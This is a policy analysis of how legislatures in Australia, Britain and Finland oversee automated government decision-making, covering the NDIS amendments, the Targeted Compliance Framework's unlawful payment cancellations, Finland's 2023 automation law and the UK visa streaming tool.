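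Brennan and colleagues argue that this power could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated. They asked Parliament to delete it, or at least to stop ministers from using it for decisions that involve judgement. The government explained that it had left some provisions off the list because the systems were still being designed. Brennan and colleagues saw this as a reason to withhold permission until ministers could show that the systems worked.

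The government's approach has some merit. Either chamber can disallow the minister's instrument, and the government has no majority in the Senate. Senators will be able to judge a specific proposal once the system exists, whereas a long list in the bill would have required them to approve systems that nobody had built. But they cannot amend the instrument, and it need not contain the rules that the program will follow. Those rules go into the chief executive's procedure, which neither chamber can disallow. Suppose the Senate allows a program to decide equipment claims, with a cost limit of $1,500 for automatic approval. With seven days' notice on a website, the chief executive could later lower the limit to $500 or add a list of items that the program must always refuse.

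### Three months in Parliament

The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026. One part of one of its five schedules dealt with automation. The rest of the bill covered eligibility, fraud, prices and a power for the minister to cut funding for certain kinds of support. The government expected the reforms to reduce spending by $37.8 billion over four years.

The Senate sent the bill to its community affairs committee the same day, with a deadline of 16 June. It refused the Greens' request for an extension to 6 August but later moved the deadline to 14 August. In its submission, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia proposed prohibiting automated decision-making altogether. The committee recommended that Parliament pass the bill. The Senate passed it four days later by 28 votes to 12, after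 a deal between the major parties and dozens of late amendments, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). The bill became law on 20 August, and the sections on automation took effect a week later.

The automation clauses barely changed. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a requirement to publish a draft procedure seven days in advance, which the government presented as a response to concerns raised in the inquiry. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, lists Senate changes of 18 August on kickbacks, whistleblowers, debts and much else, but none on automation. One of the Senate's changes will still matter to anyone who remembers Robodebt, because it requires the agency to explain to the participant why a debt exists and allow 28 days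 for a reply before recovering it.

Seven days gives disability organisations time to read a draft, but the chief executive has no duty to ask for comments or answer them. Parliament has no formal role during that week. The same amendments require the minister, when setting maximum prices, to table the agency's advice, or a summary of it, in both chambers within five sitting days. The government could have applied the same requirement to the procedures without giving up control over them.

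The agency's annual report must tell members afterwards which kinds of automated decisions the chief executive found wrong and which kinds the chief executive replaced, but it need not include how many there were. Brennan and colleagues had asked for independent testing and published error rates. The minister must also table the report of an independent review of the Act. The review must examine access to the scheme and people's rights of appeal, among other things, but it need not examine automation.

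### How the agency will calculate a plan budget

The largest decision the agency makes about most participants is how much money to put in their plan. Under the current system, officials consider which individual supports are reasonable and necessary. On 1 April 2027, the agency will start moving people to "new framework" plans, in which a formula produces a budget for the person as a whole.

An assessor will interview the participant using a standard questionnaire based on the I-CAN version 6 tool. The assessor's report will describe the support that the person needs because of the impairments that qualified them for the scheme. A budget method will then use that information to calculate the person's funding. It can sort people's needs into levels, set an amount for each level and cap the total for a type of support, such as home modifications. The amount for a level may be less than the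 support costs.

Parliament can examine some parts of this calculation much more easily than others.

| Part of the calculation | Where it sits | Can either chamber cancel a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget method, including levels, amounts and caps | NDIS rules | Yes |
| Prices and benchmarks used by the method | Agency documents, if the rules refer to them | No |
| Choice of assessment tool | NDIS rules | Yes |
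| Questionnaire and manual | Agency documents, if the rules refer to them | No |
| Permission for a program to decide the budget | Minister's instrument under section 59C | Yes |
| Tests that the program applies in place of judgement | Chief executive's procedure | No |

The entries about agency documents result from a drafting technique called incorporation by reference. The NDIS rules can adopt a document "as in force or existing from time to time", so a new edition changes the rules' effect without a new instrument. The agency must publish the document on its website, but the document is not itself an instrument. The government's reason is that prices change often and the agency keeps many of them in spreadsheets.

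Suppose the rules give people at a certain level 20 hours of help a week, at the hourly price listed in an agency document. At $70 an hour, the yearly budget is $72,800. If a new edition of the document lowers the price to $65, the budget falls to $67,600, even though the rules that Parliament saw have not changed. A change to the questionnaire could have a larger effect by moving people to a different level, and it would be harder for a member of Parliament to notice because no price would change.

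The planning provisions are not among the four that section 59C lists, so a program may not yet decide a new plan on its own. But under a note in section 59B, the agency doesn't need Parliament's permission for a program to calculate a budget or recommend one to an official. The government expects the new planning system to use software at least to that extent.

This distinction weakens the Act. Brennan and colleagues cite reports in the Guardian that staff will be unable to amend the plan the tool generates and may only request a new assessment with different inputs. An official would sign the plan, as delegates do in aged care, so a human would formally have made the decision. If the agency uses software that way, the requirements to publish a procedure, give notice that a computer decided, and include an entry in the annual report may never apply to the decisions that matter most to participants.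 The safeguards depend on who formally decides, but whether that person could have reached a different result matters more.

Appeals may not make up for this. According to the department's consultation papers, as Brennan and colleagues describe them, people will not be able to seek a separate review of the assessment, and the tribunal would have to order a new assessment instead of changing the plan. In 2024–25, 73% of the tribunal's cases led to a different decision, which suggests that people now benefit a lot from being able to challenge the agency's reasoning.

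The Act also lets some changes take effect without any decision. From February 2027, an existing plan can renew by operation of law, and the government considers that the software that renews it needs no authorisation. Brennan and colleagues question this because a person's circumstances may have changed since the last plan.

### The general law on automated decisions

The general law that the Robodebt Royal Commission proposed could have set common conditions for all 46 provisions that delegate decisions to computers, and for new ones like section 59B. It might also have covered systems that only guide an official's decision, which the NDIS Act largely leaves out.

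The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and received submissions into January 2025. By 29 May 2026, when Brennan and colleagues sent their submission on the NDIS bill, the department had announced no conclusions. Parliament therefore settled the safeguards for one of the country's largest social programmes without a general standard to compare them with. The Scrutiny of Bills Committee can ask its questions about each new provision, but if ministers give a different answer for each Act, people's rights in automated decisions will depend on which agency made the decision.

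### Britain: ministers who can define human involvement

Under British law, the first question is whether a person really took part in the decision, a question the NDIS Act neglects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the data protection rules for significant decisions that public bodies and companies base solely on automated processing. A significant decision falls under these rules if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The person affected must then receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

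An official who has to sign whatever the software produces would probably not meet that test on an ordinary reading. The British rule could therefore apply to a system like the Australian aged-care tool, even though a human delegate approves every result.

But the Act also allows ministers to make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to protect people, for instance by stating that review by an official who has no power to change the result does not count. A minister could also declare that a quick check by an official is enough, which would remove the safeguards from every decision of that kind.

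Both Houses must approve such regulations, so the UK Parliament has more control over them than the Australian Parliament has over the chief executive's procedures. However, members could not amend the regulations, and the Commons debate would probably be short. The Australian Senate is much more likely to cancel an instrument than either British House, but under the Australian Act it cannot cancel the detailed tests.

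Regulations made in 2026 require the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code will guide organisations on complying with the law, and courts must take it into account where it is relevant. The government has to lay the code before Parliament, and either House can stop it within 40 days. Members can therefore read the regulator's detailed account of good practice before it takes effect, although a minister's regulations on human involvement would override any conflicting part of the code.

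## The Targeted Compliance Framework: the law changed and the software did not

The safeguards in Australia's disability insurance law will protect people only if the agency's software follows the Act. Elsewhere in the country's welfare system, officials left old software running after Parliament changed the law. From April 2022, the law let officials decide whether to cancel the payments of unemployed people who repeatedly missed compulsory tasks. The software kept cancelling payments automatically for almost 27 months, and 964 people lost theirs without anyone making that decision.

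### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australians on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs on a largely automated computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the law and the policy. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks.

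The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) and DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) explain how the penalties build up:

1. A person misses a task. They have five business days to give a valid reason or get back in touch, and after that the system can put their payment on hold. Most people get back in touch before the payment is due. Someone who fails to do so within four weeks can lose the payment altogether.
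2. If the person had no valid reason, they also receive a demerit point.
3. After three demerits in six months, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment.
4. If Services Australia finds the tasks suitable, the person enters the "Penalty Zone" and stays there until they have met every requirement for three months.
5. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment, waits four weeks and has to apply again.

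The lowest rate of the main unemployment payment was $715.10 a fortnight in 2025, so a four-week gap cost at least $1,430.

### "Must" becomes "may"

Until 2022, an official considering a third failure only had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, under the Social Security (Administration) Act, the official "must" cancel the payment. An amending Act that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may", so an official who rejected the excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

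| Official's view | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law since then | Software until July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | No cancellation | No cancellation | No cancellation |
| No excuse, and cancellation is the right response | Must cancel | May cancel | Cancelled |
| No excuse, but cancellation is not the right response | Must cancel | May leave the payment alone | Cancelled |

When an official rejected an excuse and recorded the failure on the computer, the software immediately cancelled the payment. The software had no step for officials to consider the person's circumstances. Officials did not consider them separately either, so the cancellations in the middle row were also unlawful. Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments under a lawful process, but the Ombudsman did not estimate how many.

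Social security law already had a provision for delegating decisions to computers, but it was little help to the department. Australian courts have not settled whether a program may lawfully exercise a discretion. Even if it may, this one did not, because it cancelled every time.

### Why nobody changed the software

In April 2021, DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had concluded that the bill would not affect its own work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that conclusion, and no sign that the agency raised the point again.

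Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to how the new wording would affect automatic cancellations.

The belief that nothing needed to change had some basis. Services Australia already restored payments quickly when it accepted an excuse soon after a cancellation, and the government wanted the law to support that practice. But the new wording went much further, letting officials spare someone who had no excuse.

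The agencies did update one document, the minister's instrument on non-compliance. A committee that compared this instrument with the Act would have found no conflict, because the conflict was between the Act and the software. The agencies' own checks also missed it. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which nobody had revised. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law, but assumed that automatic cancellation did.

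### Ten months from warning to pause

Lawyers from outside the department noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. Natalie James, the department's secretary and most senior official, stopped the cancellations on 4 July. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, officials made about 360 of them after the lawyers' warning.

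The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But he concluded that it was certain enough to act once it had the draft advice. In his view, DEWR passed the risk of an unlawful decision to the people losing their payments by continuing.

DEWR did not announce the pause but mentioned it in a note to its quarterly statistics on 28 November 2024, the day after it first briefed the Ombudsman's staff.

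### What Parliament could have seen

The explanatory memorandum said that officials would gain the flexibility not to cancel a payment where cancellation was not the appropriate response, but also that the government did not intend any change of process. These statements were hard to reconcile, and a member could have asked how officials would start weighing each person's circumstances if the process stayed the same. The Ombudsman cites nothing in the memorandum about the software that carried out the cancellations, so a member would have had to learn about it elsewhere.

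While the bill was before Parliament, the national welfare body ACOSS pointed out that other laws already let computers decide on suspensions and penalties. Submissions to the Senate committee examining the bill also included warnings about automation. But the committee had little time. It took up the bill on 27 May 2021, held a hearing on 11 June and reported the same month. The contents list of the report, the Senate Education and Employment Committees' *Social Security Legislation Amendment (Streamlined Participation Requirements and Other Measures) Bill 2021* (2021), has no heading on software. The Greens senators' dissenting report included a section on the secretary's discretion.

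The Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills also twice requested a response on the bill, over loosely defined official powers and insufficient scrutiny of legislative power. Its *Index of Bills Considered by the Committee* (2021) records the requests but does not identify the clauses concerned.

The Australian Government replied to the Senate committee's report on 10 May 2024, almost three years late. It wrote that, given the passage of time, a substantive response was "no longer appropriate". By then DEWR had held the draft legal advice for about two months, and the software was still cancelling payments.

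Parliament had also written a safeguard into the Act. ACOSS had asked for a legislated code of digital protections, and the government agreed to an amendment requiring DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legislative instrument covering fairness to the individual, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. But Parliament set no deadline. DEWR drafted the instrument in 2022 and 2023, including a requirement to take reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. It then put the instrument off to wait for the general law on automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended.

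In November 2023 a House of Representatives committee called for the framework. By then DEWR had known for two months that its cancellations might be unlawful, but it did not say so publicly for another year.

Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration* reports that James gave senators a full account at an estimates hearing on 26 February 2025, after the media and a freedom-of-information request had revealed many of the details. She told them about the 985 cancellations and three software faults. Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne asked about the framework's legality. ACOSS's *Government not confident in legality of income support system* (2025) reports that neither James nor the minister, Murray Watt, could say they were confident it was operating lawfully.

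### Pauses, reviews and repayments

The separate faults arose without any change in the law. Two of them had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR's computer staff noticed one of these in April 2020, but the department misjudged it because people's obligations were suspended during the pandemic. DEWR fixed both faults in 2023, but the repair created another, which affected 73 more people. In total the faults affected 1,326 people, and DEWR repaid about 1,280 of them $1,233,527, an average of roughly $960 each.

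DEWR then had legal or technical doubts about other penalties and stopped those too. According to ACOSS (2025), the problems behind the March 2025 pauses affected over 10,000 people.

| Penalty | Start of pause | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | 4 July 2024 | On hold until early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | In use again since 26 October |
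| Cancellation after losing a job through one's own conduct | 5 March 2025 | On hold until early 2027 |
| Reduced payments for repeated failures | 6 March 2025 | On hold until early 2027 |

Deloitte finished an independent review of the software in June 2025. Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced and found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the law. The review compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None relies on heavy automation, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

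In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that both agencies had acted contrary to law, and they accepted his recommendations to them. His second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined how the agencies were compensating people and how well DEWR oversaw decisions by employment services providers. He recommended that DEWR monitor trends in those decisions.

The government's late 2025 budget update included money for compensation and for more human decision-making. James's successor, Simon Duggan, gave no amount for either in his August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. At 2025 rates, four weeks' basic payment for each of the 985 cancellations comes to about $1.4 million, but people can also claim for other losses. DEWR began inviting claims in October 2026, more than four years after the first unlawful cancellations.

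The penalty that resumed that month affects many more people. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counted more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The Centre, ACOSS and other groups objected that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. Duggan had made the return conditional on tests of the software and new guidance for staff.

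### Checking the software after the vote

Parliament examined the bill's wording, and the scrutiny committees would have examined any instrument made under it, but neither process required anyone to check a year later whether the software matched the Act. Senators could have asked about this at the regular estimates hearings, but they had no particular reason to.

Parliament could require agencies to report once they have adapted their systems to a new law. That alone would probably have failed here, because DEWR believed no changes were necessary and would have said so. A count of how often officials rejected an excuse but decided not to cancel would have been harder to get wrong. After six months it would have been zero, against roughly 220 cancellations. DEWR already publishes quarterly statistics on the framework, so adding this count would take little work. A low count can have an innocent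 explanation, but a zero would have given senators reason to question DEWR.

Ministers could also state in the explanatory memorandum which systems a bill affects and include a signed answer from the agency that runs them. Services Australia would then have had to settle its doubts about "must" before the vote, and members could have read the result. Preparing that answer would take time. DEWR consulted Services Australia only in the month before it introduced a large bill, and tracing every affected step in an old system could take longer than that. The agencies have since agreed a protocol on their roles in drafting laws, but it does not require them to tell Parliament anything.

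A stricter rule would stop an amendment from taking effect until the agency certified its software. The law and the software would then match, but in this case the harsher law would have stayed in force, and the same 964 people could have lost their payments lawfully. An agency could also delay an Act by being slow to certify. Parliament could instead set a date after which an agency may not use an automatic penalty without a certificate. Until the software was certified, the government would lose a means of enforcement, as it has since July 2024, and people would keep their payments.

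Independent testing would be the most thorough check. Deloitte's reviewers had access to the code and at least 120 documents, but no government could arrange that for every amendment. Running a few test cases, as Citron proposed for benefits software, would take much less work. A tester could have entered one person who had no excuse but did have a good reason to keep the payment, and seen the software cancel it. Testers would have to repeat the tests after every repair, because DEWR's 2023 repair introduced a new fault.

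Deadlines would be the easiest change to make. DEWR consulted the public on a draft Digital Protections Framework in September 2026, but by late October it had still not made the instrument, four and a half years after Parliament required it. The Senate's delegated legislation committee could add missing instruments like this one to its published list of outstanding promises.

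## Finland: a parliamentary committee that demanded a law first

Unlike Australia, Finland has a general law on automated decisions, largely because the Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee insisted on one. The law took effect on 1 May 2023. The committee had twice examined a bill that would have let software decide immigration matters, and both times it rejected the automation clause as ministers had written it. The second time, it also told the government to stop proposing automation for single agencies and to work out rules for the whole administration.

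### Why other committees follow its opinions

Finland has no constitutional court, so parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) does much of the work of checking bills against the constitution before they become law. Its members are MPs from government and opposition parties. They hear ministry officials and law professors, then send an opinion to the committee in charge of the bill.

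The opinion determines whether the bill can pass by a simple majority. A bill that conflicts with the constitution must instead go through the procedure for constitutional amendments, which requires a two-thirds majority after the next election, or a five-sixths vote to skip the wait. Governments rarely have that many votes. If the committee writes that a bill can pass by a simple majority only after a clause is changed, the committee handling the bill treats the change as compulsory. These conditions alter the text of the Act, unlike most of the promises that the Australian Senate's scrutiny committee obtains.

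### Two bills for the Immigration Service

The first bill, from 2018, would have let the Finnish Immigration Service make any decision in its case system by software alone, unless the nature or scope of the matter, equal treatment, a child's interests or another special reason required otherwise. The government argued that software would reduce human error, could not skip a legal provision and would free staff for cases that needed judgement.

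The committee did not object to those aims. But in February 2019, in Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* ("Committee opinion"), it said the bill could pass by the ordinary procedure only if a clause set out more exactly how the service could select matters for automation. It also asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision. The government had pointed to the experts who write the software's rules and have the power to change them, but the committee replied that such indirect responsibility was not enough. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended that spring.

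A new government brought back a revised clause that would let software decide matters the service was allowed to settle without hearing the applicant, mostly approvals and lapsed applications. The service would have to publish the algorithm, and its director general would be responsible for every automated decision. The committee rejected this clause too, in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (Perustuslakivaliokunta, 14 November 2019).

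Under section 2 of the Finnish constitution, every use of public power must be based on an Act. The committee found the clause too loose because it did not define which immigration matters it covered. The government's notes included limits under which a person would always decide cases that called for an overall assessment, for instance of whether an applicant had enough to live on or endangered public order. But the clause contained none of these limits, and the committee, unlike the Dutch parliament with SyRI, did not accept explanations in the notes as sufficient.

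Section 21 guarantees good administration, including a hearing and a reasoned decision. The committee concluded that automation does not suit decisions that need wide discretion. In immigration matters, it would accept automation only when the service granted a request that affected nobody else, or in other situations that left officials no discretion, if ministers listed those in the Act. It also wanted the Act to define "algorithm", because otherwise the duty to publish one might not give applicants anything they could understand.

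The committee's strongest criticism concerned section 118, which makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts and lets anyone wronged by an official demand punishment and compensation. The bill named only the director general, which implied that nobody else could be liable. It also left unclear which of the director general's own acts a court could examine, since no human controlled the individual decisions. The committee called the arrangement illusory and artificial. It required close supervision of the automated procedure and liability that could ultimately reach the officials behind it, though not a named official for each decision.

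The government could not rely on European data protection law instead. That law restricts decisions made solely by software unless national law authorises them with safeguards, but the committee held that rules written to protect personal data did not cover everything good administration requires.

The committee in charge of the bill could have tried to repair the clause. The Constitutional Law Committee discouraged this, because MPs would have been rewriting the core of a bill from ministry memos, without the usual preparation and impact assessment. It recommended deleting the clause and required any repaired version to come back to it. None of the 12 members who took part recorded a dissent, including the eight from governing coalition parties.

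### The authority that had not asked

The government sought a legal basis from parliament before the Immigration Service automated its decisions. The Finnish Tax Administration had already automated its decisions on a huge scale. Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman who had given evidence on the immigration bill, ruled on the Tax Administration's automated system on 20 November 2019, six days after the committee's second opinion.

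A complaint behind the case involved a 20% tax increase, according to Suksi's *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, an article on the demand that public power rest on law. Sakslin later summed up her finding in her office's statement on the draft general law, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022). She considered it regrettable that the tax authority had adopted automated decisions so widely without a proper legal study. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the government's actions, raised similar questions about Kela, the social insurance agency. Between them, the two overseers held that both agencies' automated procedures lacked the necessary basis in law.

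The tax authority was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about five million of them ordinary income tax assessments, according to the committee's opinion on the general law (Perustuslakivaliokunta, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp*). Kela made about 200,000 a year just to end or adjust one unemployment benefit. The committee had never received a bill authorising all this, so it had had no occasion to set conditions.

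### Four years to a general law

The Justice Ministry's preliminary study, *Automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvät yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeet* (February 2020), shows that the committee had also examined automation clauses in other bills, including one on patient insurance. Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen's *Assessment memorandum on the need to regulate automated decision-making within public administration* (July 2020) evaluated existing practice against the constitution and European law. A working group spent 2021 drafting a proposal, which Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022) set out. The government sent parliament a bill in September 2022.

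The test for automation had gone through several versions by 20 January 2023, when the Constitutional Law Committee gave its opinion. The committee again objected to the wording.

| Text | What software could decide | The committee's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration bill, 2018 | Any matter in the case system, with vague exceptions | No criteria for selecting matters |
| Immigration bill, 2019 | Matters the service could settle without a hearing | Still too loose, with the limits only in the notes |
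| General bill, 2022 | Matters that, in the agency's own prior view, needed no individual judgement | Legality depended on what the agency thought |
| Act of 2023 | Matters that need no individual judgement | |

The phrase about the agency's own view was a small flaw that could have had large consequences. If an agency wrongly decided in advance that cutting a family's housing benefit never required judgement, its automated cuts might have been lawful under the bill because it had considered the question. Under the Act, they would be unlawful because the test is whether the matter really needs judgement.

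The committee treated this as a matter to reconsider, but it set a firm condition for the second of the linked bills, which covered how agencies build and supervise their systems. The bill described an "automated operating process" that "produced" decisions, language the committee thought better suited to delivering services than to exercising public power. It also required "documentation" without defining the term. The committee held that such unclear rules would make it hard to establish which officials were liable.

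The Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta), which was in charge of the bills, responded in its report, *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*. It proposed changes to the second bill and removed the phrase about the agency's view from the first. It declined to add a reference to the European rules on informing people in advance, which it could do because the Constitutional Law Committee had asked it only to consider the idea. Parliament passed the laws on 23 February 2023.

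### What an agency must do before it automates

The law covers decisions that end a case without a person checking and approving them. Software may make these decisions when the matter needs no individual judgement, or when an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether an applicant had good reason to leave a job, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision.

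Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) contains these limits and people's rights, while Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) sets out the agency's duties. Together they require the following:

1. A person writes the processing rules in advance, from the Act that governs the matter.
2. The agency documents the rules so that it can demonstrate their lawfulness. It must explain how they avoid discrimination, how the agency investigates cases and how it gives reasons. A named approver checks the documents against the law.
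3. The agency tests the software against those documents before launch and whenever it changes the procedure, and names someone responsible for quality.
4. It makes a deployment decision, which states the legal grounds, the documents relied on and who made the decision, and publishes it on its website. If a later change requires a new assessment of the legal conditions, it must make a new deployment decision.
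5. It tells each person that software decided their case and where to find the deployment decision.
6. It monitors results, corrects errors without delay and names someone responsible for both. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules decided any particular case.

A person must also be able to ask the agency to reconsider, free of charge, and software may not decide that request. The only exception is for decisions that grant what the person asked for without affecting anyone else. The Administration Committee explained that the law does not create a right to reconsideration, so the agency may not automate refusals where no other law gives one. But in Australia's disability scheme, a program may refuse a claim even where the Act gives no right of review.

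These duties address the objection about the director general. If a faulty rule counts a student grant as income twice, investigators can identify who approved the rule as lawful, who was responsible for testing it and who should have noticed the error. Criminal liability rules for civil servants also cover other public employees who do this work.

The Act requires an agency to make something like a public rule before it can use its software. However, Parliament does not receive the deployment decisions. MPs can read them on agencies' websites but cannot vote on them, and no committee has to examine them.

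### Fifty million decisions in the meantime

At a steady 14.5 million a year, the tax authority made about 50 million automated decisions between Sakslin's ruling and the day the law took effect. The law then gave existing systems another 18 months to meet the requirement for human reconsideration.

Stopping the tax system was hardly an option. If each decision took an official ten minutes, 14.5 million decisions would take about 2.4 million hours, a year's work for nearly 1,500 people. An agency that automates first and seeks permission later therefore puts parliament in a weak position. The Immigration Service had to wait, and in 2022 the Interior Ministry was still working out which immigration laws it needed to change (Sisäministeriö, *Maahanmuuttovirastolle halutaan mahdollistaa myös automaattinen päätöksenteko*, 2022).

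The delay harmed people waiting for decisions. *Between algorithmic and analogue harms* (Malik and Lepinkäinen, 2022) describes asylum seekers left in uncertainty by a backlog that dated from 2015, and argues that Finland's constitutional system hampered automation, a possible remedy. The argument is stronger for simple residence permits than for asylum. The Finnish Immigration Service (Maahanmuuttovirasto, 2020) said in a consultation response on the planned law that asylum decisions often depend on an applicant's credibility and on future threats, and that clear facts are hard to identify. Automating easier permits might still have freed staff for asylum cases.

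Critics also doubt how much the law changed. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens* reports on a University of Helsinki study of how the government prepared the law. The researchers, Koulu and Esko, concluded that the process mainly secured the future of existing systems and that citizens' views were conspicuously absent.

A separate bill on tax and customs, which the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) also examined, let the tax authority keep using software to decide some requests for reconsideration, including cases where a taxpayer sent new evidence and the authority accepted the request. In *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, 2022), Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Sakslin was not convinced that the draft met European requirements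 for human review. Automatic approval is unlikely to harm the taxpayer, but it departs from the principle that a person should look at the case again.

The committee's authority also depends on other politicians accepting it. ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, has reported a debate in Finland about the committee's role in checking bills, after parliament passed contested laws on national security and social security cuts.

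### Trained models and the steps before a decision

Because a person must write the rules in advance, the law in practice excludes systems that learn from data, as the Administration Committee acknowledged. This exclusion matters mainly for routine cases with messy evidence, such as scanned receipts, which a trained model might sort more accurately than written rules. It makes less difference elsewhere, because written rules can usually decide matters that need no judgement, and the law would keep a trained model out of those that do anyway.

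A stricter reading of "individual judgement" could cause agencies more trouble. The Constitutional Law Committee warned that even a clearly worded rule can call for judgement, because Finnish officials must act proportionately. For example, a fixed surcharge for late tax returns could be excessive for someone who was in hospital on the deadline.

A much larger gap in the law concerns systems used before the final decision. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the law covers only fully automated decisions. Learning systems may therefore assist an official who makes the final decision. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, publishes deployment decisions for its automated procedures but explains that software that drafts decisions for an official falls outside the law. Australia's aged-care tool might fall outside it too, because a delegate signs off every result.

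In 2023 the committee pointed out that agencies already used automation to investigate cases and to select those a person should handle, and it advised considering general rules for these stages as well. The Administration Committee replied that it knew of no urgent need, but that the question deserved attention at a suitable time. The law therefore has no rules for a risk model like the one the Dutch tax authority used to choose which parents to check. A Finnish agency could use such a model without making a deployment decision, as long as an official decided each case.

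## Public registers of government algorithms

An algorithmic register is a published list of the algorithms that public bodies use, with a description of each. Finland's published deployment decisions cover only software that decides cases on its own, but a register can also cover tools that sort cases for an official or choose whom to check. Governments have found registers easier to introduce than laws because an official can publish an entry without a vote in parliament, though this also means that members cannot vote against an entry. A register helps a legislature only if it includes the systems that matter and members use it to question ministers about them.

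### The visa tool

The British Home Office used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications. The tool rated each application red, amber or green, based partly on the applicant's nationality, and officials examined the red ones more closely.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, began a court case over the Home Office's immigration "streaming tool" with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that JCWI challenged the tool as discriminatory under the Equality Act and as irrational. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a note from the charity's barristers, describes the feedback loop behind the irrationality claim. Officials were more likely to refuse applicants with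 "suspect" nationalities, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping those nationalities on its list.

Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applications, and officials should refuse 100 from each. Officials examine the first country's applications closely and sceptically, so they refuse 90 weak applications and 60 good ones, a refusal rate of 15%. They glance at the second country's and refuse 50 weak applications and 10 good ones, a rate of 6%. If the department lists every nationality with a rate above 10%, the first country stays on the list, although its applicants were no worse than the second's.

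On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and the suspension began on 7 August. No court decided whether the tool was unlawful. According to Computer Weekly (2020), the department promised a new process by 30 October and planned to assess how it would affect equality and data protection.

MPs had known about the tool for more than a year. After press reports in June 2019, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked an urgent question about it in the Commons. The immigration minister, Caroline Nokes, answered that the tool only allocated applications and that officials decided them. MPs had no official description of the tool to check her answer against.

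Britain now has a standard form for describing government algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. If the Home Office had been required to complete one in 2019, members of Parliament could have learned the following.

| Part of the entry | What it would probably have shown about the visa tool |
|---|---|
| Owner and supplier | The responsible team and any company that built the tool |
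| Purpose | Sorting applications by risk |
| Decision process | How a red rating affected the official's work, and how applicants could challenge a refusal |
| Data | Nationality as an input |
| Risks and assessments | Any equality assessment, and the department's answer to the risk of discrimination |

The line about data would have mattered most, because with it Onwurah could have asked the minister to justify the use of nationality 14 months before the Home Office dropped the tool. But the form does not require a list of suspect nationalities or refusal rates by nationality, and members would have needed both to find the feedback loop.

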